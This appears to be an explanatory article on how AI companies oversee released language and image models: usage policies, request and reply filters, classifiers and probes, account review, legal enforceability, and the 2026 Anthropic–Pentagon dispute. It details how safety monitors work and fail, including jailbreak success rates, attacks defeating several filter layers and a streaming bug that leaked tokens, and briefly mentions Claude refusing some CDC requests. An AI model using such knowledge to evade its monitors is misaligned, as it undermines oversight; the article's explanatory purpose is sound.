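# Oversight after release: usage policies, filters, monitoring and enforcement for generative language and image models

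## What it means to oversee a model after release

Generative models are programs that produce text or pictures on request. The companies that run them, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok), restrict what people do with them partly through training. Oversight after release means running the other measures, which surround the finished model: a contract that lists forbidden uses, programs that screen requests and replies, staff who review suspicious accounts, and penalties for people who break the rules.

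Most oversight after release happens in the system built around a model, while the model itself stays unchanged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey written by more than 100 independent experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing.

### Where a check can sit

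A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Because the reply is produced one token at a time, a company can inspect it while it is being written and cut it off. The company can also inspect the text that goes in or the finished reply. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update*, add some less obvious places to inspect: the hardware, the model's internal computations, and the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer.

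Many image models, such as Stable Diffusion, instead use a process called diffusion. *SafeGuider* (2025) describes this process as starting from random noise. Over many steps, a neural network estimates how much of the image is noise and removes a little of it. The user's written prompt, converted into numbers, steers each step. Because the early steps show little but noise, the natural places for a check are the request, including any photograph the user uploads, and the finished picture.

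*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) expresses output filtering as a formula. A model M receives a prompt x and generates an output y from the distribution M(y|x). A separate filter G then acts on y, and the user receives y′ = G(y). Engineers can change G without changing M. A filter on requests would be another function, applied to x before the model receives it.

### Built-in and post-hoc safeguards

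A built-in safeguard is a protection that the developer puts into the model through its training data, training or design. According to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, OpenAI runs classifiers (programs that score how likely a text or image is to break a given rule) over the training data of its image models to keep out explicit material. Another safeguard is adversarial training, in which developers write attacks on their own model and train it to refuse them.

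A post-hoc safeguard is a protective measure around the finished model that the company can change without retraining the model. Examples include usage policies, filters on replies and account bans. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when testing turns up harmful outputs, staff can update the reward models, which score answers during training, or adjust the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's messages. The first remedy is built-in and the second is post-hoc, though both may address the same fault.

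Some measures combine policy and training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public set of rules for how its models should behave. It reads like a policy, but OpenAI trains its models to follow it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as covering "the model, not the entire product". Anthropic's counterpart is a "constitution" for Claude, which the company calls "a crucial part of our model training process", as quoted in ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. Editing either document doesn't change a model already in service until the company trains on the new text or puts it into a prompt.

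The system prompt is also a mixed case. A company can rewrite it at will, which makes it post-hoc, but it works only because the model was trained to give such instructions priority. The classifiers Anthropic uses as filters are themselves Claude models, some of them specially trained, but they are still post-hoc safeguards because the company can retrain or replace them without changing the model that responds to the user.

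### Developers, operators and users

Most requests involve a developer that makes the model, an operator that builds a product on it, and a user who types into the product. One company may be both developer and operator, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. Anthropic calls the businesses that build products on a model "operators", while OpenAI's documents call them "developers", because they are software developers who buy access to its models.

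How much any of these parties can control depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on a company's servers, so the company can read or block any request and change the rules for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, called weights, and run the model themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of release options, from models that outsiders cannot access at all, through chat apps and paid programming access (an API), to full release of weights, data and code. Once the weights are released, the developer cannot recall the copies or guarantee that anyone installs a fix.

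Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and found that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial production. This finding assumes a cooperative company and a user with low to medium skill. Someone who can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) can remove the controls inside it, though controls that a platform applies outside the model can still work.

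### A text request, step by step

Suppose a business sells small shops a writing assistant built on another company's hosted model. A user asks it for thirty versions of an email warning customers that their bank account is locked. The user might be planning a fraud or preparing a training exercise for shop staff.

Oversight starts with accounts. The user may have an account with the operator, and the operator has one with the developer. The developer can see the operator's traffic but cannot tell one user from another unless the operator passes on an identifier. Anthropic lets operators decide whether to send identifiers and asks them to hash any they send (scramble them into codes), so that it can trace a violation to one user while protecting that user's privacy. In ChatGPT and Claude's own app, the developer holds the users' accounts itself, so it can already tell users apart.

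Next, the operator's software places its system prompt before the message, perhaps with an instruction to stick to shop business. Users typically do not see this text. OpenAI can also insert its own messages, and it acknowledges that the operator may not know they exist.

A filter then scores the request before the model replies, using the user's words and perhaps the earlier conversation. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each designed to detect one kind of harm. If one detects a likely attempt at spam, for example, the system can steer the reply by adding instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation. In a narrow set of cases, it prevents the model from replying.

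Now the model generates an answer or a refusal, and its built-in safeguards take effect. OpenAI notes that the model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and that it rarely has full information about the user's situation or any information about the safeguards outside it. Unless the product supplies earlier conversations, the model has no record that the same person asked for the same email yesterday under another pretext.

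The output filter has better evidence than the request filter had, because it can check whether the written email contains a link asking for a password. If the reply passes, the user sees it. The service can log the exchange and any flags, and every later step of oversight relies on those logs.

Later review can consider more evidence than any earlier step. Anthropic monitors for potentially harmful cyber use through hierarchical summarisation, in which software summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together for signs of misuse across an account. For example, emails that might look like diligent work in a batch of thirty look like a campaign when an account produces three thousand in a week. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), its trained staff examine flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over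 time. Their access to user information is limited and runs through secure systems.

Any sanction comes last. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, limits on access and termination, and gives the law, the severity of the violation and the user's record as factors in the choice. Users can appeal. If conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. In the shop example, the developer deals with the operator, and the operator, which knows its own customers, is responsible for warning or suspending the person who wrote the request.

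### A photo edit, step by step

In a harder case, a user uploads a holiday photograph of a colleague to ChatGPT and asks for a version in which she wears only underwear. OpenAI described how such a request is handled in its September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 (version 2.6 has since followed). OpenAI is both developer and operator here, so it can see the user's account from the start.

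Before a request reaches the image model, a language model compares it with OpenAI's policy and can refuse it. OpenAI also lists hash matching among its general detection methods. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Anthropic uses it on its products to find child sexual abuse material among uploaded images. It would not flag the colleague's photograph, which is new and legal.

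If the request gets past the refusal stage, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, checks the text and photograph together. This matters because "change her outfit" and a beach snapshot are each harmless alone. If the request passes, the image model produces the edit, and the safety model checks the finished picture before the user can see it. Pictures that pass carry a metadata record and an invisible watermark, both showing that AI made or altered them. OpenAI also monitors offline afterwards and can act against the account.

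These checks all rely on words, pixels and account records, which don't show whether the colleague agreed to the edit. The policy therefore has to either forbid a whole class of pictures or allow them even though some will be abusive.

People cannot do this checking by hand. The Next Web reports that OpenAI counts more than 3 billion images a week across its products, or about 5,000 every second. Automatic checks have to do nearly all of it, and their error rates affect much of what users experience.

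### Measuring a filter's errors

Recall is the share of real violations that a filter catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real violations. A classifier usually gives a score, and the company sets a threshold above which the system acts. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more harmless material, which leads to over-blocking (the refusal or removal of legitimate content).

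Recall can be roughly estimated from OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT Images 2.5. The company tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With the larger of its two models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a forbidden picture that would have reached the user. Dividing 21.9 by the sum of 21.9 and 1.09 gives a recall of about 95%. The same calculation gives a recall above 99% for sexual content and about 78% for the category that covers violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. The estimate is rough because some blocked prompts might have produced harmless pictures. The prompts were also hostile, unlike ordinary traffic, and the published results don't include a false positive rate, the share of innocent requests that the safeguards block.

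That missing number matters most when violations are rare. If p is the share of requests that break the rules, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

If a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate screens a million requests, of which 1,000 break the rules, it catches 950 violations but also flags 9,990 harmless requests. Its precision is about 9%, so a company that banned everyone it flagged would be wrong about ten times for every time it was right. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% raises precision to about 49%. This is a strong reason to let a filter block a single reply automatically but require human review before a ban.

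### Why companies add safeguards afterwards

Rules change faster than companies can retrain models. OpenAI says its models do not fully match its Model Spec partly because training may lag behind changes to the document. External filters are modular and easy to update, as *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out, although they cover only the categories and examples that their makers thought to include. Sometimes companies change the interface instead. During the 2024 US election campaign, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, to find out when Claude might give voters outdated information. Anthropic then added a banner that directed people to an up-to-date voting site.

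Much misuse can also be detected only once people are using the model. OpenAI describes a long tail of situations that appear only at scale and that no training process can fully cover. Some cannot be detected in a single exchange, because a message that looks harmless alone can be part of a worrying pattern across several conversations. Better training on individual replies would not solve this, because the evidence lies outside the reply.

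The same model can also power both a novelist's writing tool and a homework app for children, which need different limits on violence. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) argues that a model's built-in defaults follow its maker's principles, which are often vaguely worded and which the organisations using the model cannot control. It proposes that these organisations write their own policies and enforce them outside the model. Different users of one product can also need different restrictions. Before Anthropic launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it found in tests that the tool could help people generate and spread spam. One of its responses was an option to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. Because every account uses the same model weights, a restriction on one account has to be applied outside the weights.

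Companies also want a second line of defence because models' built-in safeguards sometimes fail. In a November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reported that attackers using inputs written to get past models' safeguards succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts. If a model wrongly complies with one harmful request in twenty, an output filter misses one harmful reply in twenty, and the two fail independently, then only one harmful request in 400 gets through both. The failures may not be independent when the attacker is determined, and the same update cites research in which attacks designed to break each layer in turn defeated several layers together. There is still disagreement over whether companies should put more of the effort into training instead.

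## Usage policies: what they forbid and how they bind

Usage policies form part of a company's contract with its users. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish theirs as separate documents. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, writes its rules into its terms of service. Those terms take effect without a signature when a customer sees them and keeps using the product.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) distinguishes usage policies, which govern what users do, from model behaviour policies, which govern what the model does. OpenAI's Model Spec is a model behaviour policy. A company's filters don't exactly match its usage rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* warns users that running into a block does not by itself mean they have broken a rule, and Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* warn that a request that passes the filters may still be forbidden.

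### How a policy is built

Most of Anthropic's policy consists of bans that apply to everyone, such as those on writing malware, designing weapons and producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Some of these bans have exceptions. For example, a security researcher may look for weaknesses in a computer system if its owner has agreed.

Other uses are legal and often valuable but can do serious harm when the model is wrong, so Anthropic allows them on conditions. For example, an employer may use Claude to rank job applicants, but a qualified person with authority to change the ranking must review it before the employer acts on it. The employer must also tell applicants that it used AI. Other rules apply mainly to operators. A public-facing chatbot must disclose that it is an AI, and anyone who builds an agent (software that carries out tasks by itself) is responsible for what it does through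 the tools connected to it.

Under the policy, Anthropic also monitors use and can warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a user whom it merely suspects of a violation. Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) go further and let the company ban anyone "at any time, and for any reason". Its guidelines add that it may act against users who violate the spirit of the rules. Such clauses let a company respond to abuses it didn't foresee, but they also make it hard for users to predict what will get them banned.

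Companies also allow exceptions to their policies. Google may waive its rules for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. OpenAI approves some otherwise forbidden uses for individual partners, and Anthropic negotiates different restrictions with some governments. The published policies are therefore an incomplete guide to what a particular customer may do.

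The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows how the company came to rely on checks after release. In early 2021 it still ruled out whole products, such as tweet generators. It required businesses to register their applications until November 2022, when it dropped registration and turned to automated and manual monitoring for violations. Since 29 October 2025 one policy has covered all its products. The version in force since 20 November 2026 requires prior approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, and for platforms that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models.

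### Three uses under four policies

The four companies differ most over political campaigning. Midjourney forbids images for political campaigns and any attempt to influence an election. OpenAI also bans campaigning, but its help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A candidate may use ChatGPT to draft a speech she will give herself, but her staff may not use it to write different fundraising emails for different groups of voters, even if a person checks each one before it goes out.

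Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans misleading claims about democratic processes that are meant to deceive, but not campaigning itself. Klyman listed Anthropic in 2024 among the developers that prohibited political content, but it has since moved towards Google's position. Anthropic now targets deception and disruption, including fabricated endorsements, automated calls that hide their artificial origin, and content designed to keep people from voting. An honest, openly signed mass mailing would therefore break OpenAI's rules but apparently not Anthropic's or Google's.

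The companies mostly regulate images of real people by consent and intent instead of banning likenesses outright. All of them prohibit some form of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning real or generated intimate pictures of an identifiable person who did not agree to them. OpenAI also forbids using someone's photorealistic image or voice without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Google forbids undisclosed impersonation "in order to deceive", and Anthropic exempts clearly labelled parody. Users of Midjourney's image editor promise that they have permission from anyone shown in the pictures they upload.

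All of these policies would forbid the user from having a colleague's holiday photograph changed to show her in underwear without her consent. However, intent is as hard for the company to verify as consent.

The third use is automated decisions about people. OpenAI prohibits automating high-stakes actions without human review in twelve areas, including housing, credit, employment and medicine. The earlier version, OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025), referred to "decisions". The new wording covers "actions" and mentions transactions and submissions, so it suits agents better. Google asks for human supervision only where an automated decision has a "material detrimental impact on individual rights". Midjourney has no such rule and, as an image generator, has little need for one.

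Anthropic's rule is the most detailed. The reviewer must have the training or experience to judge the output, and a licence where the law requires one. Some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim, need no review. Claude may not be used for decisions about whether to arrest, charge or sentence someone, even with review. Anthropic said in an August 2025 policy update that its high-risk requirements applied only when outputs reached consumers, but the current text applies them to anyone who uses Claude for a listed kind of recommendation.

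OpenAI and Google don't define "human review" or "human supervision" in these policies, so it is unclear whether a clerk who approves hundreds of rejections an hour would satisfy them. Anthropic requires the reviewer to "meaningfully review" each recommendation, which is stricter but still open to interpretation.

### Klyman's count of restrictions

Developers differ widely in how many uses they explicitly prohibit. Klyman went line by line through the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and listed 127 distinct uses that at least one of them prohibited. Anthropic explicitly named 69 of these, and OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer, named 46 each. At the low end, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, which makes the Falcon models, named six.

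Developers named misinformation and harassment most often, with 26 naming each. Twenty-one named harm to children or CSAM, nine political content, seven weapons and four eating disorders. Klyman reads the prominence of misinformation as a sign that some developers may respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm or legal liability. The counts exaggerate the differences between policies, because all 30 prohibit illegal content. A developer that never mentions CSAM still forbids it wherever it is illegal.

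Some of these numbers are out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the four developers whose policies named eating disorders in 2024, but both companies' policies do now. Klyman found more generally that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use and rarely disclose how they enforce their decisions.

### From developer to operator to user

The user who asked the small-shop writing assistant for thirty bank-warning emails has probably never seen the developer's policy. Anthropic tries to cover such users by applying its policy to everyone who submits inputs, including the customers of businesses that build on Claude. But Henderson and Lemley (2025) point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that terms of service can bind at most the people who deal with the AI company. If the user deals only with the operator, the developer has to rely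 on the operator to put equivalent rules into its own terms and enforce them.

Some users reach models through cloud platforms, which may distribute models from several developers with different policies. When Klyman wrote, Amazon Web Services distributed models from seven developers, including Amazon itself. He measured the similarity of two policies as the share of the 127 categories that both named or both omitted. Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on fewer than 60% of the categories. A platform could enforce all seven sets of rules separately, or take the strictest rule in each category and apply it to every model. Klyman found little evidence that platforms were using the available tools to enforce developers' policies.

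Developers have since written rules for these middlemen. OpenAI requires approval for platforms that offer direct access to its models, but not for ordinary apps that use a model to power a feature. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale, including services that route other people's requests through a consumer subscription.

Usage terms can also pass liability to users. Midjourney's users must cover the company's costs if someone sues over what they made, while the company limits its own liability to what the user paid in the previous twelve months. Klyman objects that users are often the wrong people to hold responsible. It may be reasonable to blame someone who generates self-harm content to spread it, but not a vulnerable person who turns to a model while thinking of hurting themselves.

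The person harmed may have no rights under the contract. Midjourney's terms give no benefits to third parties unless they expressly say so. If the colleague's picture had been made with Midjourney's editor, she probably could not sue for breach of the user's promise to get her permission, and would have to rely on some other law.

### What a company could win in court

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, distinguish technical enforcement from legal enforcement. A developer enforces its rules technically when it trains a model to refuse, blocks a request or closes an account, and it can do this without anyone's permission. In January 2024, for example, OpenAI banned the account behind a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, then a US presidential candidate. To enforce its rules legally, a developer would have to ask a court for damages or an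 injunction, an order to stop. As of their 2025 article, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model maker that had tried this, even though users had openly broken the terms many times.

A licence to use a song has force because the owner could otherwise sue the person who copies it for copyright infringement. Henderson and Lemley argue that AI companies probably hold no copyright in what their models produce. The weights may not qualify either, because a court could see them as purely functional. Without copyright, the company has to rely on the contract alone, but federal copyright law overrides some claims under state law, including some contract claims. Under this doctrine, called preemption, courts in some parts of the United States will not enforce a term that forbids copying something copyright leaves free. Henderson and Lemley expect limited help from federal laws against hacking and breaking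 digital locks.

Clauses against competitors are the most vulnerable to this argument. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models' outputs to train substitutes for its products, or even to grade another model's answers for use in training. Such a ban restricts copying material that may belong to nobody, and it could be challenged under antitrust law. A competitor could avoid the contract by collecting ChatGPT answers that other people had posted online. Henderson and Lemley think that rules against harmful uses have somewhat better, though still uncertain, prospects.

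Winning might not bring much money either, because Midjourney's terms send most disputes to private arbitration, where each side pays its own lawyers whatever the result. Either side can still ask a court for an injunction in the meantime.

Defenders of usage policies can answer that a company seldom needs a court, because if it hosts the model, it can close an account without proving that it owns anything. Klyman adds that corporate customers will probably comply because their lawyers dislike risk, and that most individuals have no interest in making forbidden content. The policies also influence the safeguards in the model. For example, OpenAI reduced the amount of erotic material in GPT-4's training data because such content violated its usage policies.

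These answers are convincing for rules backed by some technical measure, but weaker for the rest. Henderson and Lemley found that models would give medical, financial and legal advice of the kind their makers' terms restricted. No filter can reliably separate a phishing email from a legitimate one that looks identical. With open-weight models, the developer may have no account to close when a user breaks the rules.

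Henderson and Lemley are also unsure that stronger enforcement would be good. A law that let a company sue a fraudster might also let it threaten researchers and rivals. Midjourney once told users in its terms that if their copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You". Researchers were then investigating whether image models could reproduce protected works, and the company removed the line after they complained. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI to prohibit.

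### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US military tested how far a usage policy can bind a customer more powerful than the company when no technical measure supports the rules. The military had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025 through other companies' platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Claude Gov's monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the software could not intervene. Anthropic had relaxed many of its usual restrictions for the military, such as the one on offensive cyber operations, but had always kept two, which banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court described the military's usage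 policy as "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with any federal agency. He also said the government might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Between then and 3 March the government designated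 the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the restrictions by arguing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that military decisions belong to the government and offered to help the department switch suppliers.

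The government objected to a private company setting limits on lawful military operations. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. In court, government lawyers at first claimed that Anthropic had backdoor access to its deployed models. After they backed away from that claim, their remaining argument specific to Anthropic was that the department could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press. They also cited a 2025 incident in which the commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The court found no sign that the CDC thought the limits malicious or was unhappy with how Anthropic had resolved the problem.

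The case went to two courts because the government had used two separate legal powers. The district court in California issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March (Law360, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al*, 2026). On 27 August it ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, and that the designation it was reviewing violated the statute. The court noted that the department remained free to choose another AI supplier.

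The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to consider continued integration of Claude into its systems a national security risk covered by the law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because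 it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Both cases concern the penalties, so they leave open whether Anthropic could have enforced its two restrictions in court. The dispute complicates the idea that such terms are a mirage. The department tried hard to remove a clause that Anthropic could neither monitor nor enforce, which suggests that a large institution may expect to be held to what it signs. OpenAI's November 2026 policy sets similar limits, barring its national security customers from mass domestic surveillance and requiring them to preserve human judgment over the use of force.

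Anthropic, however, has lost much of the Pentagon's business by keeping the clause. After the August ruling, Under Secretary Emil Michael said the company was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Michael had said in June that the department was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Anthropic's technology, and MeriTalk notes that the California ruling does not require the department to resume using it.

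## Filters on text going in and coming out

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, express the task of a text filter as a formula, based on their work at Meta. Given content C and a policy P, the filter estimates

p = Pr(y = 1 | C, P),

where y = 1 means that C violates P. The system acts if p ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold. Engineers choose τ by running the filter on labelled examples that they kept out of its training and finding the value that gives the precision or recall they want. C can be a request, a reply or both together, and the same formula works for images.

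The best threshold for blocking a message depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a message has probability p of being a violation, letting a violation through does harm m, and blocking a harmless message does harm b. Blocking is the better choice when pm > (1 − p)b, or equivalently when p > b/(b + m). The threshold should be 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 1% if a missed violation is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block.

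This calculation assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities, so that about 20% of messages with a score of 0.2 are violations. Many filters' scores are not that accurate. Liu and colleagues found that when a model reasons in writing before it gives a label, its scores bunch near 0 and 1, because the reasoning often contains the conclusion. Moving the threshold then changes little. One of their remedies is to run the model several times on the same message and average the scores.

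### When violations are rare

Suppose a service handles 10 million messages, and 1 in 10,000 violates its policy. A filter with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.5% catches 950 of the 1,000 violations. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 9,999,000 messages, which is 49,995. Of the 50,945 messages it flags, 950 are violations, so its precision is about 1.9%, with about 53 false alarms for every violation it catches.

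If lowering the threshold raised recall to 99% and the false positive rate to 2%, the filter would catch 990 violations but wrongly flag 199,980 messages. It would catch 40 more violations than before and flag 149,985 more harmless messages, or about 3,750 for each extra catch. That might be worthwhile for a filter that detects instructions on making a nerve agent, but hardly for one that detects insults.

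A second check helps much more. Suppose the service sends only the flagged messages to a second filter with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If the two filters' errors are independent, about 903 violations and 500 harmless messages remain flagged, and precision rises to about 64%. Overall recall falls to about 90% because each filter misses some violations. The second filter runs on about 0.5% of the traffic, so the company can afford a far more expensive one.

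The benefit of a second filter depends heavily on whether its errors are independent of the first one's. Two filters trained on similar data may both mistake a nurse's question about overdoses for a threat of self-harm. If the second filter wrongly confirms 20% of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%, about 10,000 harmless messages stay flagged and precision is only about 8%.

### Word lists and trained classifiers

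The filter that needs the least computing power is a list of forbidden words. It gives p = 1 if a listed term appears and p = 0 if none does, so there is no threshold to adjust, and anyone can see why it flagged a message. Lists work well for text that is nearly always a problem, such as the web address of a known scam, but badly when the meaning depends on context. A list that includes "kill" flags a programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process, and it misses a threat that contains none of the listed words.

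A trained classifier learns from examples that people or other models have labelled. OpenAI's moderation service, for instance, returns a separate score for each of several kinds of harm, and Meta's Llama Guard is a language model trained to sort messages into a fixed set of hazard categories. Smaller classifiers run quickly and need little computing power.

Most of the work comes before the classifier is put into use, because it learns the policy from labeled examples. When the policy changes, someone has to relabel examples and retrain the classifier. Liu and colleagues describe a process in which policy staff first label a few hundred examples to set the standard. The staff then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week, often with several rounds of correction. Getting from a few hundred labels to a few thousand good ones usually takes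 several months.

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which equally accurate trained classifiers labeled the same content differently because of minor choices during development. Whether a service blocks a borderline message may therefore depend on arbitrary development choices that no policy mentions.

### Language models that take the policy as input

A more expensive approach is to give a language model the written rule along with the message and ask whether the message breaks it. Google's ShieldGemma, described in *ShieldGemma* (2024), does this with one rule at a time. The prompt contains the user's message, a definition such as that of hate speech, and an instruction to begin the answer with "Yes" or "No". The software doesn't need to wait for a written answer. It takes the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words and computes

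p = [exp(L(Yes)/T) + α] / [exp(L(Yes)/T) + exp(L(No)/T) + 2α],

where L is the logarithm of a word's probability. With T = 1 and α = 0, the values Google used in its tests, p is simply the share of "Yes" in the two probabilities combined. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" 0.6, then p is 0.3/0.9, or one third. Raising T above 1 or α above 0 pulls the score towards one half, which makes the filter less extreme in its judgments.

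Google trained ShieldGemma on 10,500 labelled examples, which cover six kinds of harm and were mostly written by language models. A company can change the definition of a harm in the prompt, but it may get poor results if the new definition differs much from those in the training examples.

Chakrabarti, Klyman and colleagues designed CoPE to avoid this problem. CoPE is a 9-billion-parameter model that takes any written policy and a piece of text, and returns a single token, 0 or 1. The team trained it on policies that contradicted each other. For each subject, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions, and for some subjects they made more versions by removing a definition or a protected group. The same post might break one version and comply with another, so the model had to use the text of the policy and could not succeed just by learning what hateful posts usually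 look like.

This method works only if each policy gives a clear answer. To find vague wording, the team had a language model rephrase each policy without changing its meaning, labelled the same posts under both wordings, and had people examine the posts whose labels differed. They then revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels nearly matched. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* addresses vagueness with a fixed format in which each rule lists what a reply may and may not contain and how the model should decline.

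On the team's own hate speech test, CoPE had 89% precision and 93% recall, while GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, had 97% precision and 78% recall. On harassment, CoPE's precision fell to 69% and its recall to 78%. GPT-4o flagged nothing wrongly but caught only 17% of violations. The team tested only English text and left out rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what the author intends. A filter would need such rules to tell a fraudster's bank-warning email from one written for a training exercise.

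Speed also limits filters. Chakrabarti and colleagues say that a model that takes more than 100 milliseconds cannot filter content in real time, but they say only that CoPE takes less than 200 milliseconds on a data-centre chip.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released as an open-weight model in October 2025, takes longer because it reasons in writing before it gives a label. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model interprets the developer's policy each time it runs, so the developer can change the rules without retraining it. The written reasoning also lets staff see how the model reached its label. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger version scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test of several policies, against 43.2% for GPT-5. It adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands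 of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks. TechInformed notes that such a model can need too much computing power and time to run on every message. Such models are better suited to a second check, or to a new rule that has no labelled examples yet.

### Probes that use the model's own computations

A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model produces internally, called activations, as it processes each token. It costs far less than a second language model because the main model has already done most of the work. In its simplest form, a linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability:

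p = σ(w·a + b),

where a is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) use Google's open-weight Gemma models to compare how much computation a probe and a separate filter model need. A probe on all the layers of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate filter model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

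A company can use a probe only if it has access to the model's activations, so an operator that buys access to a hosted model generally cannot add one. The developer also has to train a new probe for each model, because the activations differ.

Companies can run a filter that needs little computation on everything and a more demanding one only on doubtful cases. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this idea to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, which quickly discarded the parts of a picture that plainly held nothing of interest. It also cites a 2025 study in which a probe backed by a language model performed almost as well as the language model alone, with little more computation than the probe needed. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) applies the idea within a single probe, which first computes a simple score and adds more complex terms only if that score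 is uncertain. This method often matched the accuracy of the full calculation while using only slightly more parameters than a linear probe.

### Checking a reply while it streams

Chat services show replies as the model writes them, because users dislike waiting. Filters for these services therefore usually score the reply repeatedly as it grows. Checking only the complete reply would make users wait, and checking only the first few words would miss most violations.

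*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output classifier at Anthropic that estimates, after each token, the probability that the whole reply will be harmful, based on the text so far. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply. The system cannot take back words the user has already read, so a good classifier has to raise its estimate before the harmful details appear. The surrounding software also has to respond promptly. In one test, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply.

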